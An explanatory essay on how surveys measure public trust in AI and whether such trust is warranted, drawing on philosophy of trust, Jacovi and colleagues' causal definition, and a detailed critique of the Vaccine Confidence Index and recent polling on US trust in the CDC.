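# Measuring Whether Public Trust in AI Is Warranted

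## What a trust score measures and what makes trust warranted

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of ordinary people to depend on AI systems, and on the companies and agencies behind them, when any of these could let them down. Pollsters, universities and consultancies measure it by asking people whether, or how much, they trust AI. They publish a raw trust score, which is either the share who say yes or the average rating. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) observe that people who call trust in AI important usually mean that adoption depends on it, which makes distrust an inconvenience. Nobody can tell from a raw trust score alone whether people ought to trust the systems.

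Two imaginary towns have hospitals that use the same software to look for tumours in chest X-rays, and a survey finds that 62% of adults in each town trust it. In one town, an outside auditor checks a sample of scans every year, the local paper prints the results, and most residents know roughly how often the software misses a tumour. In the other, the manufacturer has paid for billboards showing a kindly doctor, and nobody has published an error rate. If a bad update doubled the number of missed tumours in both hospitals, the paper in the first town would report the change and the trust score there might fall to 35%. In the second town, the billboards would stay up and the score would remain at 62%.

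Before the update, nobody could have distinguished the towns by their trust scores. The residents of the billboard town were also right about their software, which was then exactly as good as the audit town's. But their trust came from persuasion, since the same billboards would have worked equally well for software that missed half of all tumours.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

Trust is an attitude. Many psychologists use a definition from research on organisations, which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that the party will do what is needed. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition for AI. Trustworthiness is a property of the other party. A system, firm or agency is trustworthy in some matter if it is competent, honest and reliable in that matter. Reliance is a behaviour.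 A physician who accepts a program's predictions, an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), is relying on the program whatever she feels about it.

Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Someone may think highly of the X-ray software and still ask for a human reader, because a missed tumour would be so harmful. A patient whose hospital offers nothing else relies on the software without necessarily trusting it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology, describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but shifted their own judgements about equally far after advice from either.

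Many philosophers instead distinguish trust from reliance by the possibility of betrayal, since someone who merely relies on another can only be disappointed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Katherine Hawley's example of a person who counts on a friend to bring lunch. If the friend has never committed to bringing any, that is reliance. But if the two have talked over tomorrow's meal and looked forward to it, a friend who arrives without food owes an apology. Software makes no commitments, so some philosophers conclude that people can only rely on it and that "trust in AI" is a confusion. Everett and colleagues allow that this may be correct, but they consider it a separate question from how people treat AI. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". Even if people can only rely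 on the software, the firms that sell it and the agencies that approve it do make commitments.

Survey researchers use "confidence" to mean a belief that something works and is safe. Confidence requires less than trust, since a person can have confidence in a vaccine she will never need. The international vaccine surveys, the longest-running comparable effort, measure confidence in this sense.

Questionnaires often mix trust with trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues examine a widely used scale from 2000: "The system has integrity" is about trustworthiness, "I can trust the system" is about trust, and "I am familiar with the system" seems to be about neither, since a person can trust something unfamiliar. A product could therefore score higher on this scale just because it has been around longer. Everett and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate trust from expectations about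 what a system can do, and they are not sure it would be desirable. They ask only that researchers state which they mean. The separation seems worth some trouble when asking whether trust is warranted, because a researcher can check whether someone's belief about how often the software misses a tumour is right, while a willingness to depend on the software is neither right nor wrong.

### O'Neill on well-placed trust

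The philosopher Onora O'Neill has objected to the public use of trust scores since at least her BBC Reith Lectures. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), excerpted from those lectures, describes what happens when a pollster asks someone about trust in a whole profession. She might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, or her bank with a current account but not with her life savings. To answer, she has to average these judgements and discard the distinctions. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill suggests that "To do what?" is the sensible reply to "Do you trust fishmongers?"

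Her larger objection is to the idea that society should have more trust, which the talk calls "a stupid aim". Trust benefits the person who places it only if the other party deserves it. Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, while parents who refused the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) for fear of its risks trusted too little and exposed children to measles. If people trusted everyone more, those children would have been better protected, but the next fraudster's clients would be worse off. She proposes that people aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, and a single measure of total trust cannot show progress towards that aim.

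In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, O'Neill argues that a high trust score isn't even indirect evidence that people have found something trustworthy. She compares the inference to an advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong, and answers that they can. When a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll found that 90% of Britons generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, it established only what Britons would say about the two professions. Evidence about trustworthiness is much harder to get. O'Neill thinks the reason is fundamental, since an untrustworthy party has to hide the fact or its scheme fails. Anyone who sets out to deceive will try to produce the signs that people take for trustworthiness, so a successful deceiver would also have a high trust score.

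O'Neill is also sceptical of what people tell pollsters. Britons who said they were suspicious of water companies still drank tap water, though they could have bought bottled. When people have a choice, what they do is better evidence of trust than what they say. When they have no choice, she concedes, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. People have no choice about much of the AI they encounter, so their use of it is poor evidence of whether they trust it.

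O'Neill concludes that research into which systems of accountability work would be far more useful than surveys of public trust, "however obtained". Her premises don't seem to support so strong a conclusion. They show that the level of trust alone can't tell us whether the trust is well placed, but they don't rule out a useful survey that names a specific task, asks what respondents know, and compares the answers with an external benchmark, meaning evidence of trustworthiness gathered without asking the public, such as a safety record. O'Neill also relies on polls herself at times. In the audit lecture she treats reports of falling trust as a sign that decades of stricter accountability had gone wrong, while in the later talk she finds little evidence of a fall over twenty years.

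### Trust that trustworthiness causes

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), makes the informal notion of "well placed" trust more precise, and its definition is the closest the field has to a standard one. The definition starts from a contract (O'Neill's "To do what?"), which is any behaviour that someone expects of a system, written down or not, such as "finds at least nine in ten tumours" or "does not discriminate by race". A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in that respect and accepts vulnerability to what it does. If she sees no risk, there is no trust, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on some trivial task does not measure anything of interest.

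Trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it. More exactly, a person's trust in a system to keep a contract is warranted if some change in the system's ability to keep it would, at least in theory, change her trust, and unwarranted otherwise. Distrust works the same way, and Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want people to distrust a system in the respects where it fails.

Their example is a program with an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the two are correlated in the market. But if a user trusts the program because of how it looks, making the model worse won't change her trust, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. They cite a study of doctors in which an interface could raise confidence in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy.

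The definition suggests a test in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, by handicapping it, improving it, or swapping in a version that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

Jacovi and colleagues use the size of the change to indicate how much of the trust was warranted. In the two towns, the faulty update served as the second step. Trust changed by 27 points in the audit town and did not change in the billboard town.

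The test is harder to use than it looks, for three reasons. First, a poll taken too early can miss warranted trust. If the update goes out on a Monday and the pollster calls on Tuesday, the audit town's score will not have changed either, because the audit isn't out yet, but the trust is still warranted by the definition. Second, a fall from 62% to 35% does not mean that the remaining 35% trusted blindly, since software that misses twice as many tumours as before might still be worth using. Third, trust can change for the wrong reason. A false rumour would have lowered the audit town's score just as fast as a true report, so a fair experiment needs a companion in which the advertising or gossip changes and the software stays the same. Fully warranted trust would change only in the first experiment.

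All this is feasible in a laboratory. Outside one, researchers may not degrade a hospital's software to see whether people living nearby notice, so they have to wait for recalls, accidents and scandals and study whether people notice those.

Jacovi and colleagues also limit their definition to trust in a model, which matters for studying public opinion. They treat trust that rests on the developer as trust between people, and consider it ill-defined to ask whether such trust is warranted in their sense. Their reason is that people fail for causes that have little to do with capability or intention. For example, someone able and willing to keep a promise may catch a cold. This is a fair worry about a single promise, but it has less force for a regulator that has made thousands of decisions, where one can ask whether public trust would drop if the regulator started approving bad products. Extending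 the causal idea to institutions goes beyond what Jacovi and colleagues claim, but it keeps the central test of whether trust responds to trustworthiness.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Researchers studying autopilots and factory control rooms had faced much the same problem earlier. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a much-cited review, assesses trust by three properties.

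Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and what it can do. If the X-ray software finds 90 of every 100 tumours and a resident expects about 90, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects 99, she may skip a second opinion she needs, which Lee and See call misuse. If she expects 50, she may refuse a useful tool, which they call disuse.

Resolution is how finely people's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose one program finds 95% of tumours and another finds 65%, and people rate their trust in them at 8 and 7 out of 10. Resolution is low because a large difference in capability has produced only a small difference in trust.

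Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. A radiologist who trusts the software on tumours but not on hairline fractures shows functional specificity. One who trusts it less in the week after an update, and more again once it is stable, shows temporal specificity.

People's expectations can be right on average without having resolution, or have resolution while being wrong on average. Imagine that half the programs on the market find 95% of tumours and half find 65%. People who expect 80% from every program are right on average but have no resolution. People who expect 70% from the good programs and 40% from the bad ones underestimate every program by 25 points, but would still choose a good program over a bad one every time. Resolution is thus close to what a survey designer would call discrimination, the degree to which people trust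 trustworthy systems more than untrustworthy ones.

Schlicker and colleagues object that it is unclear how any degree of trust could match a system characteristic such as accuracy, which is easy to miss when the examples use percentages. A trust rating of 7 out of 10 cannot be called too high or too low for software that is right 90% of the time, because the two numbers have no common unit. Calibration makes sense for an estimate, such as how many tumours in a hundred a program finds, but much less sense for a feeling of trust. The objection applies less to resolution, which requires only a ranking. But good resolution does not establish that trust is warranted either. If rich firms built both the best models and the best interfaces, people who judged programs only by their appearance would still rank them quite well.

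### Luck, good reasons and honest error

The word "calibrated" also blurs a distinction that philosophers make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust that is well-grounded, because the trusted party is trustworthy, from trust that is justified, because, for example, the person has good evidence. Schlicker and colleagues similarly distinguish an accurate assessment of a system from a justified one. Either can occur without the other, and neither is quite the same as warranted trust in the causal sense. Four residents of the two towns illustrate the most important combinations.

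| Resident | Does her trust match the software? | Does she have good reasons? | Would her trust follow a change in the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the billboards; the software is sound | Yes | No | No |
| Read an honest audit; the software is sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read a skilfully forged audit; the software is faulty | No | Yes | No |
| Copied a friend who reads the honest audits; the software is sound | Yes | Few | Yes, through the friend |

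The resident in the billboard example is lucky that her trust fits the software's record. Carter, in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, treats trusting as a performance with an aim, like a shot at a target. On this kind of view, a shot that a gust of wind carries into the bullseye is successful but not a good shot. A survey that compared her trust with the software's record would not detect that she was only lucky.

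The reader of the forged audit did everything anyone could ask of her, and the forger is to blame for her mistake. Schlicker and colleagues warn against accusing such people of poor calibration when the relevant evidence was never available to them. The remedy is better evidence, which a campaign to make the public more sceptical would not provide. If survey respondents trust a system that later fails, their trust does not prove they were credulous. To judge that, a researcher has to find out what they could have known at the time.

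The resident who copied her friend could say little about why she trusts the software, and in an interview about her reasons she might score no better than the woman who saw the billboards. But if the software got worse, her friend would read about it and tell her. Her trust is therefore warranted in the causal sense, even though she could not explain why. Most people's trust in most technology, if it is warranted at all, is probably warranted in this way.

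### Judging AI at second hand

Even the careful readers in the audit town have only read a journalist's account of an auditor's report on a manufacturer's product, and have never looked at a scan themselves. Schlicker and colleagues' trustworthiness assessment model describes how people judge a system in circumstances like these. It adapts older theories of how people judge each other's personalities, which, like a system's actual trustworthiness, can't be observed directly. People infer that trustworthiness from cues such as a published error rate, the polish of the screen, a certificate or a colleague's remark.

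Whether the inference is accurate depends on the cues and on the person. A cue has to be relevant, and many are not. For example, designers can give any system a human-like manner, which tends to raise trust whether the system is good or bad. A relevant cue also has to be available, and facts about training data often aren't. The person then has to notice the cue, which is hard if it is a link in grey type at the foot of a page, and give it proper weight. People misjudge this weight in known ways. Laypeople seem to give more weight to a handful of their own experiences than to large-scale tests, and an error early in someone's use of a system counts for more than the same error later.

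On this model, trustworthiness also depends on the person's own standards and situation. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, who both want a program to identify melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90% accuracy. If the program is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, it meets the standard only for the person with light skin. When a national survey finds that one group trusts such a program less than another does, the gap may be warranted, in which case closing it by persuasion would do harm.

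The second half of the model describes how judgements spread. Everyone who assesses a system leaves cues for others. The designer tests it and writes a manual; a certifier reads the manual, runs tests and issues a label; a hospital manager sees the label and makes a speech about the system; a nurse tells a friend that the system works fine. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues, and call those that come from the system itself primary cues. Secondary cues save people a great deal of effort, but errors can enter at any step. A cue may be fraudulent, as Volkswagen's emissions data were, sincere but mistaken, or incomplete, as when a designer reports overall accuracy but not the share of real tumours the program catches. A label may also be honest by its issuer's standard of fairness while the reader assumes a different one. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment.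 Several of its claims about individual judgement rest on earlier studies, while its account of how judgements spread is more a guide for future research.

Knowles and Richards go further and argue that the public has no real alternative to second-hand judgement. Most theories of trust in AI describe a user who assesses a particular system, decides to accept the risk, and then acts. Members of the public can do none of this, because they lack the expertise, often don't know that an AI is involved, and have no decision to make when a bank or a welfare office uses one on them. The paper says they "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". They can trust or distrust AI only as an institution, meaning the rules, and the powers to enforce them, under which companies build and deploy these systems. On this account, they need "the sanction of authority" in the form of expert auditors with access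 to proper documentation and the power to get harmful systems withdrawn.

Knowles and Richards conclude that explaining to the public how an AI works doesn't build trust and may do harm, because it implies that people ought to check the system for themselves. They think it is better to announce publicly when a harmful system has been found and shut down. They also argue that people distrust AI mainly because they are aware that there is little enforcement, not because they don't understand the technology. They base this claim about public psychology on sociological theory and offer no survey or experiment to support it.

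Authority can be merely for show, since a seal of approval is a cue like any other and a manufacturer can print one on a billboard. Knowles and Richards count certification in favour of trust only where a genuine audit supports it, but a member of the public looking at the seal cannot see the audit. O'Neill is less willing to defer to experts. She writes that well-placed trust "grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance", and holds that arguments from authority establish nothing. Reading more sources doesn't necessarily help, because they borrow from each other. A respondent who names five reasons for trusting the X-ray software may be repeating one press release.

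The two positions are closer than they sound if the inquiry can be about the auditor. O'Neill treats audit as a legitimate source of indirect evidence, provided that non-experts can use the results, and she accepts that checking has to stop somewhere, because each checker must also be trusted. A resident of the audit town can't read an X-ray, but she can find out who pays the auditor and whether it has ever made a hospital switch its software off. That record is only modest evidence, because an auditor that has never done so may have been given only good software to check.

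## The Vaccine Confidence Index and its critics

Parents judge vaccines at second hand, much as the residents of the audit town judge their hospital's software. Few have read a clinical trial, and most go by what a nurse, a relative or a government has told them. The Vaccine Confidence Index tracks the outcome around the world with a handful of survey questions. It comes from the Vaccine Confidence Project, a research group that the anthropologist Heidi Larson founded at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine in 2010. (Larson later started the Global Listening Project, whose surveys include questions on AI.)

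### From a pilot to 149 countries

The Vaccine Confidence Index began with a pilot in Georgia, India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, which had all experienced a vaccine scare or boycott. *Measuring Vaccine Confidence* (Larson, Schulz and colleagues, 2015) modelled it on the Consumer Confidence Index, which tracks how optimistic people are about the economy. Forecasters follow consumer confidence because optimistic people spend more, whether or not their optimism is justified. Larson and colleagues likewise wanted to measure vaccine confidence as a sentiment that influences what parents do.

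The pilot defined confidence as trust in the vaccine, in the person who gives it, and in the officials who decide which vaccines to offer. Interviewers asked people how much confidence they had in immunisation programmes. They also asked parents of young children whether they had ever hesitated to vaccinate and what they did in the end. The Georgian team left out the confidence questions, but in the four countries with usable answers, parents with less confidence were more likely to have hesitated.

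But parents who gave the same answer behaved very differently from country to country. Among parents with no confidence at all, 17% in India had hesitated, compared to 50% in Pakistan. In India and the UK, hesitation rose sharply between "a lot" of confidence and "a little", while in Pakistan and Nigeria the jump came between "a little" and "not very much". Larson and colleagues suspect that the phrases may not have translated evenly. The samples also included only 36 hesitant parents in India and 48 in the UK. The paper found no level of confidence that was enough in every country.

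By 2020 the group had far more data and different questions. De Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, combined 290 national surveys of 284,381 adults in 149 countries, carried out between September 2015 and December 2019. Respondents said how far they agreed with three statements:

- "I think vaccines are important for children to have"
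- "I think vaccines are safe"
- "I think vaccines are effective"

The index normally has a fourth statement, on whether vaccines are compatible with the respondent's religion. The 2020 study left it out because the Wellcome Global Monitor, a 2018 survey that supplied about half the data, did not include it. The 2015 definition included trust in the people who give vaccines or decide on them, but the three remaining statements are all about vaccines, so that trust no longer counted towards the score. The study did use questions about trust in doctors and governments, but only as possible influences on whether parents vaccinate.

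### The score and the model

Each statement has its own score, which is the share of people who strongly agree with it. Coverage over time is thinner than the total suggests, since 67 countries had a single survey in the whole period and only the Philippines had six. De Figueiredo and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate the scores at dates when nobody was asking. It is called a multinomial logit Gaussian process, and in its usual form it looks like this:

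share giving answer *k* at time *t* = exp(*f*ₖ(*t*)) / [exp(*f*₁(*t*)) + exp(*f*₂(*t*)) + exp(*f*₃(*t*))]

Answers fall into three groups: strongly agree, strongly disagree, and anything else. Each group has its own curve *f* over time, and the higher the curve, the more people give that answer. The division makes the three shares add up to 100%. Using a "Gaussian process" means, roughly, treating smooth curves as more likely, so a survey in May is good evidence about that June but poor evidence about June two years later. The researchers drew 10,000 samples of the shares that fit the surveys, took the average as their estimate, and used the narrowest range containing 95% of the samples to show the uncertainty.

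The range around each estimate matters when reading the results. The estimated share of people who strongly agreed in late 2015 that vaccines are safe was 86.1% in both Bangladesh and Liberia, so the two countries would have the same colour on a map. But the estimate for Liberia is much less certain, with a range of 67.1% to 97.7%, compared with 83.7% to 88.1% for Bangladesh.

A bigger problem is that de Figueiredo and colleagues merged every answer between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" into one category. They did this to make the surveys comparable, because pollsters had offered different intermediate options, such as "tend to agree" or "somewhat agree". They assumed that people with the strongest views would choose an extreme regardless of the other options. They acknowledge that this assumption needs testing and that merging the answers may hide important information.

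The index counts only people who strongly agree, so it can give the same score to countries with very different levels of doubt. Suppose that in one country 30% strongly agree that vaccines are safe, 60% somewhat agree and 10% somewhat disagree, while in another 30% strongly agree, 10% somewhat agree and 60% somewhat disagree. Both countries score 30%. In January, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 81% of US adults were confident that the MMR vaccine is safe for children, but only 48% were "very confident". A scoring rule like the index's would give a score nearer 48%.

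Some of the gaps between countries are so large that they may reflect differences in how readily people choose the word "strongly" as well as differences in opinion. By the model's estimate, 96.3% of people in Ethiopia strongly agreed in late 2015 that vaccines are important for children, compared with 2.7% in Georgia.

### Why importance predicted vaccination best

De Figueiredo and colleagues also used the Wellcome survey to test whether confidence was associated with vaccination. They measured uptake by whether parents said that any of their children had ever received a vaccine against childhood diseases, counting "don't know" as no. A parent who accepted one dose for one child ten years ago and has refused every vaccine since would therefore count the same as a parent whose children have had every dose on schedule. The measure also depends on parents' memories. Few parents in the survey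 reported having no vaccinated child.

Countries where more people strongly agreed that vaccines are important had more parents reporting vaccination. The correlation was 0.45 (uncertainty range 0.31 to 0.57), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For beliefs that vaccines are safe and that they are effective, it was 0.28 each (0.12 to 0.42). Squaring the correlations shows that belief in importance accounts for about 20% of the variation between countries, and the other two beliefs for about 8% each. Importance probably has the stronger correlation, but this is not certain because the ranges overlap. High confidence was associated with vaccination within 66 countries, and trusting health workers more than family or friends was associated with it within 43.

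These findings do not establish that confidence causes vaccination. The researchers tested each influence without adjusting for the others. Parents also reported their current beliefs and past behaviour, and having their children vaccinated may have led some of them to think vaccination was important.

The result is a problem for anyone hoping to copy the index for AI. A vaccine's safety and effectiveness bear directly on whether it deserves trust. Its importance depends largely on need, and a parent may think a vaccine is important because measles is spreading, yet have serious doubts about its safety. A survey designer who kept only the question that best predicted adoption would drop the questions most relevant to warranted trust.

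### What validation against behaviour establishes

The index is one of many instruments, and psychologists have tested several of the others more thoroughly. Shapiro, Kaufman and colleagues (2021), in *A critical review of measures of childhood vaccine confidence*, compared 14 of them for a World Health Organization working group. They recorded whether researchers had ever examined six things:

- whether the questions form distinct groups (factor structure)
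- whether answers to related questions go together (internal consistency)
- whether people give similar answers on a second occasion (test-retest reliability)
- whether respondents understand the questions as intended (cognitive interviewing)
- whether the score goes with similar scales and not with unrelated ones (convergent and discriminant validity)
- whether it goes with vaccination, or the intention to vaccinate (criterion validity)

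Parent Attitudes about Childhood Vaccines, a 15-question American survey, had a tick for all six. The Vaccine Confidence Project's set of four statements was the only instrument with none.

The missing ticks are less serious than they sound, because they mean that nobody had checked, not that the index had failed. The review's search dates from April 2019, so it missed the 2020 study, whose correlations with uptake are a form of criterion validity. Shapiro and colleagues also note that the project aimed to monitor the world, not to develop a psychological scale. They had themselves helped to develop four of the rival instruments and were working on a new one. Still, respondents in 149 countries may not all take "vaccines are safe" to mean the same thing, and cognitive interviews would have been a way to find out.

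A survey validated in one setting may not be valid in another. Scores on the well-tested American survey correlated with whether young children were vaccinated, but the correlation disappeared when researchers adapted the survey for parents of adolescents.

Criterion validity is the check that public health agencies care about most, and twelve of the 14 instruments had a tick for it. If a score correlates with vaccination, an agency can use it to find places where uptake may be low. But the check cannot distinguish warranted trust from trust produced by persuasion. In the billboard town, residents who trusted the X-ray software would be more likely to let it read their scans, so a trust question there would pass easily. None of the six checks compares people's beliefs with the vaccine's actual record. Vaccine researchers could omit that comparison because other scientists had already established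 that the routine childhood vaccines they were asking about were safe and effective. Nobody can assume the same about "AI" in general.

### Goldenberg on mistrust of institutions

The philosopher Maya Goldenberg objects mainly to how vaccine research explains hesitancy, and less to its statistics. Her book *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021) rejects three common explanations, that hesitant parents are ignorant, irrational or hostile to experts. *Vaccine Hesitancy by Maya J. Goldenberg* (de Melo-Martín, 2021) summarises her argument that many of these parents need not dispute that vaccines benefit the population. They want to know whether a vaccine is safe for their own child. Officials tell them that the population-wide risk is reasonable, which does not answer their question, so more information does not help.

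Goldenberg thinks the underlying problem is that people distrust scientific and medical institutions, sometimes with good reason. She points to the commercialisation of medical research and to past and present racism in medicine. De Melo-Martín, who agrees with nearly all of this and has made similar arguments, describes the remedy as reducing the sources of "warranted mistrust".

One claim is that vaccine-hesitant people distrust institutions in particular. Krastev, Krajden and colleagues, including Goldenberg, surveyed 1,541 Canadians in spring 2021 for *Institutional trust is a distinct construct related to vaccine hesitancy and refusal* (2023). More hesitant respondents had less trust both in people they knew and in institutions, but their trust in institutions was significantly lower. In *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust* (2026), De Maria, Branda and colleagues also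 conclude that trust in institutions is among the strongest predictors of vaccine acceptance, though they chose the studies they reviewed by judgement rather than by a fixed protocol.

The other claim is that institutions have earned the distrust. Surveys can't support this claim, as O'Neill's objection to trust scores implies, so Goldenberg has to argue for it from history and from research on how medicine treats minorities. That is the right sort of evidence, but it is much stronger for some communities than for others. A Black American who knows that government doctors in the Tuskegee study left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades has a reason for mistrust that a wealthy parent who has read a false rumour about autism lacks. If neither strongly agreed that vaccines are safe, the index would count them the same.

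### Giubilini and colleagues on candour

In September 2021 the committee that advises the British government on vaccines declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for all healthy 12- to 15-year-olds. It judged the medical benefit too small, given uncertainty about rare heart inflammation. American officials were recommending the vaccine for the same age group, and within days the British government decided to offer it too, partly to prevent further disruption to schools. *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* (Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, 2023) uses the case to argue that experts are trustworthy only if they disclose uncertainty, disagreement among themselves, and the values behind their advice. Science alone could not settle whether to start vaccinating children, because how much evidence is enough is partly a question of values.

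Giubilini and colleagues also explain why parents depend on this candour. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five ways for a layperson to choose between experts who disagree: compare their arguments, count how many experts take each side, check credentials, look for conflicts of interest, and look at track records. Giubilini and colleagues think none of these would have helped parents much in 2021. Most parents can't assess the arguments, both sides had good credentials and track records, hidden incentives are hard to detect, and a majority view may reflect pressure to conform.

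If Giubilini and colleagues are right, honesty may not produce a high confidence score. The British committee's statement showed the openness they ask for, yet it may well have made some people less willing to agree strongly that vaccines are safe. An expert who plays down the uncertainty may keep the score up until a harm comes to light, as one did with a dengue vaccine in the Philippines before confidence there collapsed. Giubilini and colleagues expect candour to increase trust eventually. They support this empirical prediction with selected cases rather than a test, but their account of what makes experts trustworthy doesn't depend on it.

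It is harder for them to say whose disagreement deserves disclosure. They speak of a "reasonable minority" of experts and accept that people will differ on what counts as reasonable. But opponents of vaccination also present themselves as a brave minority, and some have had credentials. Andrew Wakefield, whose discredited research linked the MMR vaccine to autism, was a doctor with a paper in a leading journal.

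### Who paid for the surveys

Goldenberg counts commercial influence among the sources of distrust, which raises the question of whether vaccine makers paid for the index. The 2015 pilot declares no competing interests. The 2020 study lists the European Commission, the Wellcome foundation and a British research council as its funders, and states that they had no role in its design, analysis or writing. None of these is a vaccine maker, but the list doesn't cover other grants the researchers may hold.

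Shapiro and colleagues, whose review left ticks missing from the index's row, declare more ties to industry than either of these. One author is a paid consultant to the vaccine maker Merck, the World Health Organization and the main US public health agency. Another holds a research grant from Sanofi Pasteur and runs a company that has trained staff at vaccine makers. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, funded the review.

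Such ties are a poor reason to doubt the percentages that de Figueiredo and colleagues reported, because anyone can recalculate them from the published raw survey data. They are a better reason to examine which questions a survey includes. The index has no question about whether companies put profit before safety, although parents often raise the subject. However, Shapiro and colleagues, despite their declared ties, listed profit among the topics that existing instruments tend to leave out.

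### An early warning, but of what?

De Figueiredo and colleagues can reply to critics like Goldenberg that they never set out to judge who is right. They describe a common measure with a baseline as "an early warning system", and regard countries where confidence drops as candidates for closer study. The index is useful for this even though it can't distinguish a minor problem from a serious one.

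This is a good answer to the complaint that three statements cannot explain why people hesitate, but it is less convincing about how to respond when confidence falls. In the same sentence, the paper describes the warning as a way to prompt intervention "to avert drops in vaccine confidence and acceptance", which assumes that a drop should be prevented. If confidence in a vaccine falls because the vaccine is dangerous, the right response is to withdraw the vaccine.

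It is also unclear how early the warning is. In the paper's main example, the Philippines, the group measured the fall in confidence after the scare had already been in the news. The scoring probably delays the warning further, because people whose doubts are growing may well move from "tend to agree" to "tend to disagree" before they reach "strongly disagree", and the index cannot register that move. In 2015 Larson and colleagues hoped that repeated surveys would eventually show which levels of confidence come before a crisis, but the 2020 study does not attempt to identify them.

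### American trust in the CDC since 2025

Events in the United States have since provided a rough test of the dispute. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. He said this was necessary to restore public trust. In January 2026 the CDC finished cutting the number of diseases against which it recommends routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Kennedy predicted that the change would "rebuild trust in public health".

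Polls, by contrast, found that trust in federal health agencies was falling. In a January KFF poll, 53% of people who had heard of the new schedule said it made them trust the agencies less, and 14% said more. *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell by 27 points in a year. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which has asked similar questions since 2021, dates the decline in confidence in the CDC and two other federal health agencies to 2025. Medical Economics (2026) reports the figures from the center's latest survey, in August.

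| Subject of the question | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the CDC's health recommendations | 77% (spring 2025) | 50% (spring 2026) | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation |
| Confidence that three federal health agencies give trustworthy information | 72–74% (September 2024) | 59–61% (August 2026) | Annenberg, in Medical Economics |
| Confidence in one's own doctor or nurse | 88% (September 2024) | 87% (August 2026) | Annenberg, in Medical Economics |
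| Belief that childhood vaccines are "very safe" | 63% (2025) | 57% (2026) | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation |

Trust fell steeply in the agency that had changed, only slightly in vaccines, and not at all in people's own doctors. This pattern is close to what Lee and See call specificity, and it is hard to explain if the public is simply ignorant or hostile to medicine. No poll isolates the effect of dismissing the advisers, because too much else happened in the same months, including budget cuts and a White House warning about Tylenol and autism.

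People's reasons also concerned the institution. In the Harvard poll, 68% agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal recommendations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026) reports an Annenberg survey in which 67% had confidence in the agencies' career scientists and 43% had confidence in the agencies' leaders. On this evidence, Goldenberg's diagnosis fits the American case much better than the diagnoses she rejects.

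KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes falling childhood vaccination rates, rising exemptions from school requirements, and the return of measles on a large scale. The Vaccine Confidence Index would have missed most of this. Its three statements are about vaccines, and in October KFF (2026) still found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines among supporters of both parties. The same poll found that about half of parents wrongly believe it is healthier to space vaccines out. President Trump has ordered that the MMR vaccine be split into three separate injections, so a parent who spaces them out could strongly agree with all three statements and still leave a toddler exposed to measles for longer.

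### Partisanship as a rival explanation

Americans may simply trust the CDC when their own party runs it. PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations* (2026) reports that Republicans were the only group in the Harvard poll whose trust rose, from 63% to 67%. OrthoAtlanta's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026), a news report on the same poll, reports that trust among Democrats fell from 92% to 34%. If trust depended only on which party was in power, it would not be warranted, because it would not depend on whether the CDC was trustworthy.

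Other polls make this look too simple. In January, with Kennedy in charge, KFF found that 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans trusted the CDC for reliable information on vaccines. Republican trust had been about 51% the previous April, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* (2026), so it had, if anything, fallen (the margin of error for each party is six points). The parties were about level when KFF asked about health information in general, according to its polling dashboard, updated in July (KFF, 2026). In an earlier Annenberg survey, described in SSRS's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*, people in every party preferred the American Medical Association's advice on vaccine safety if it conflicted with the CDC's.

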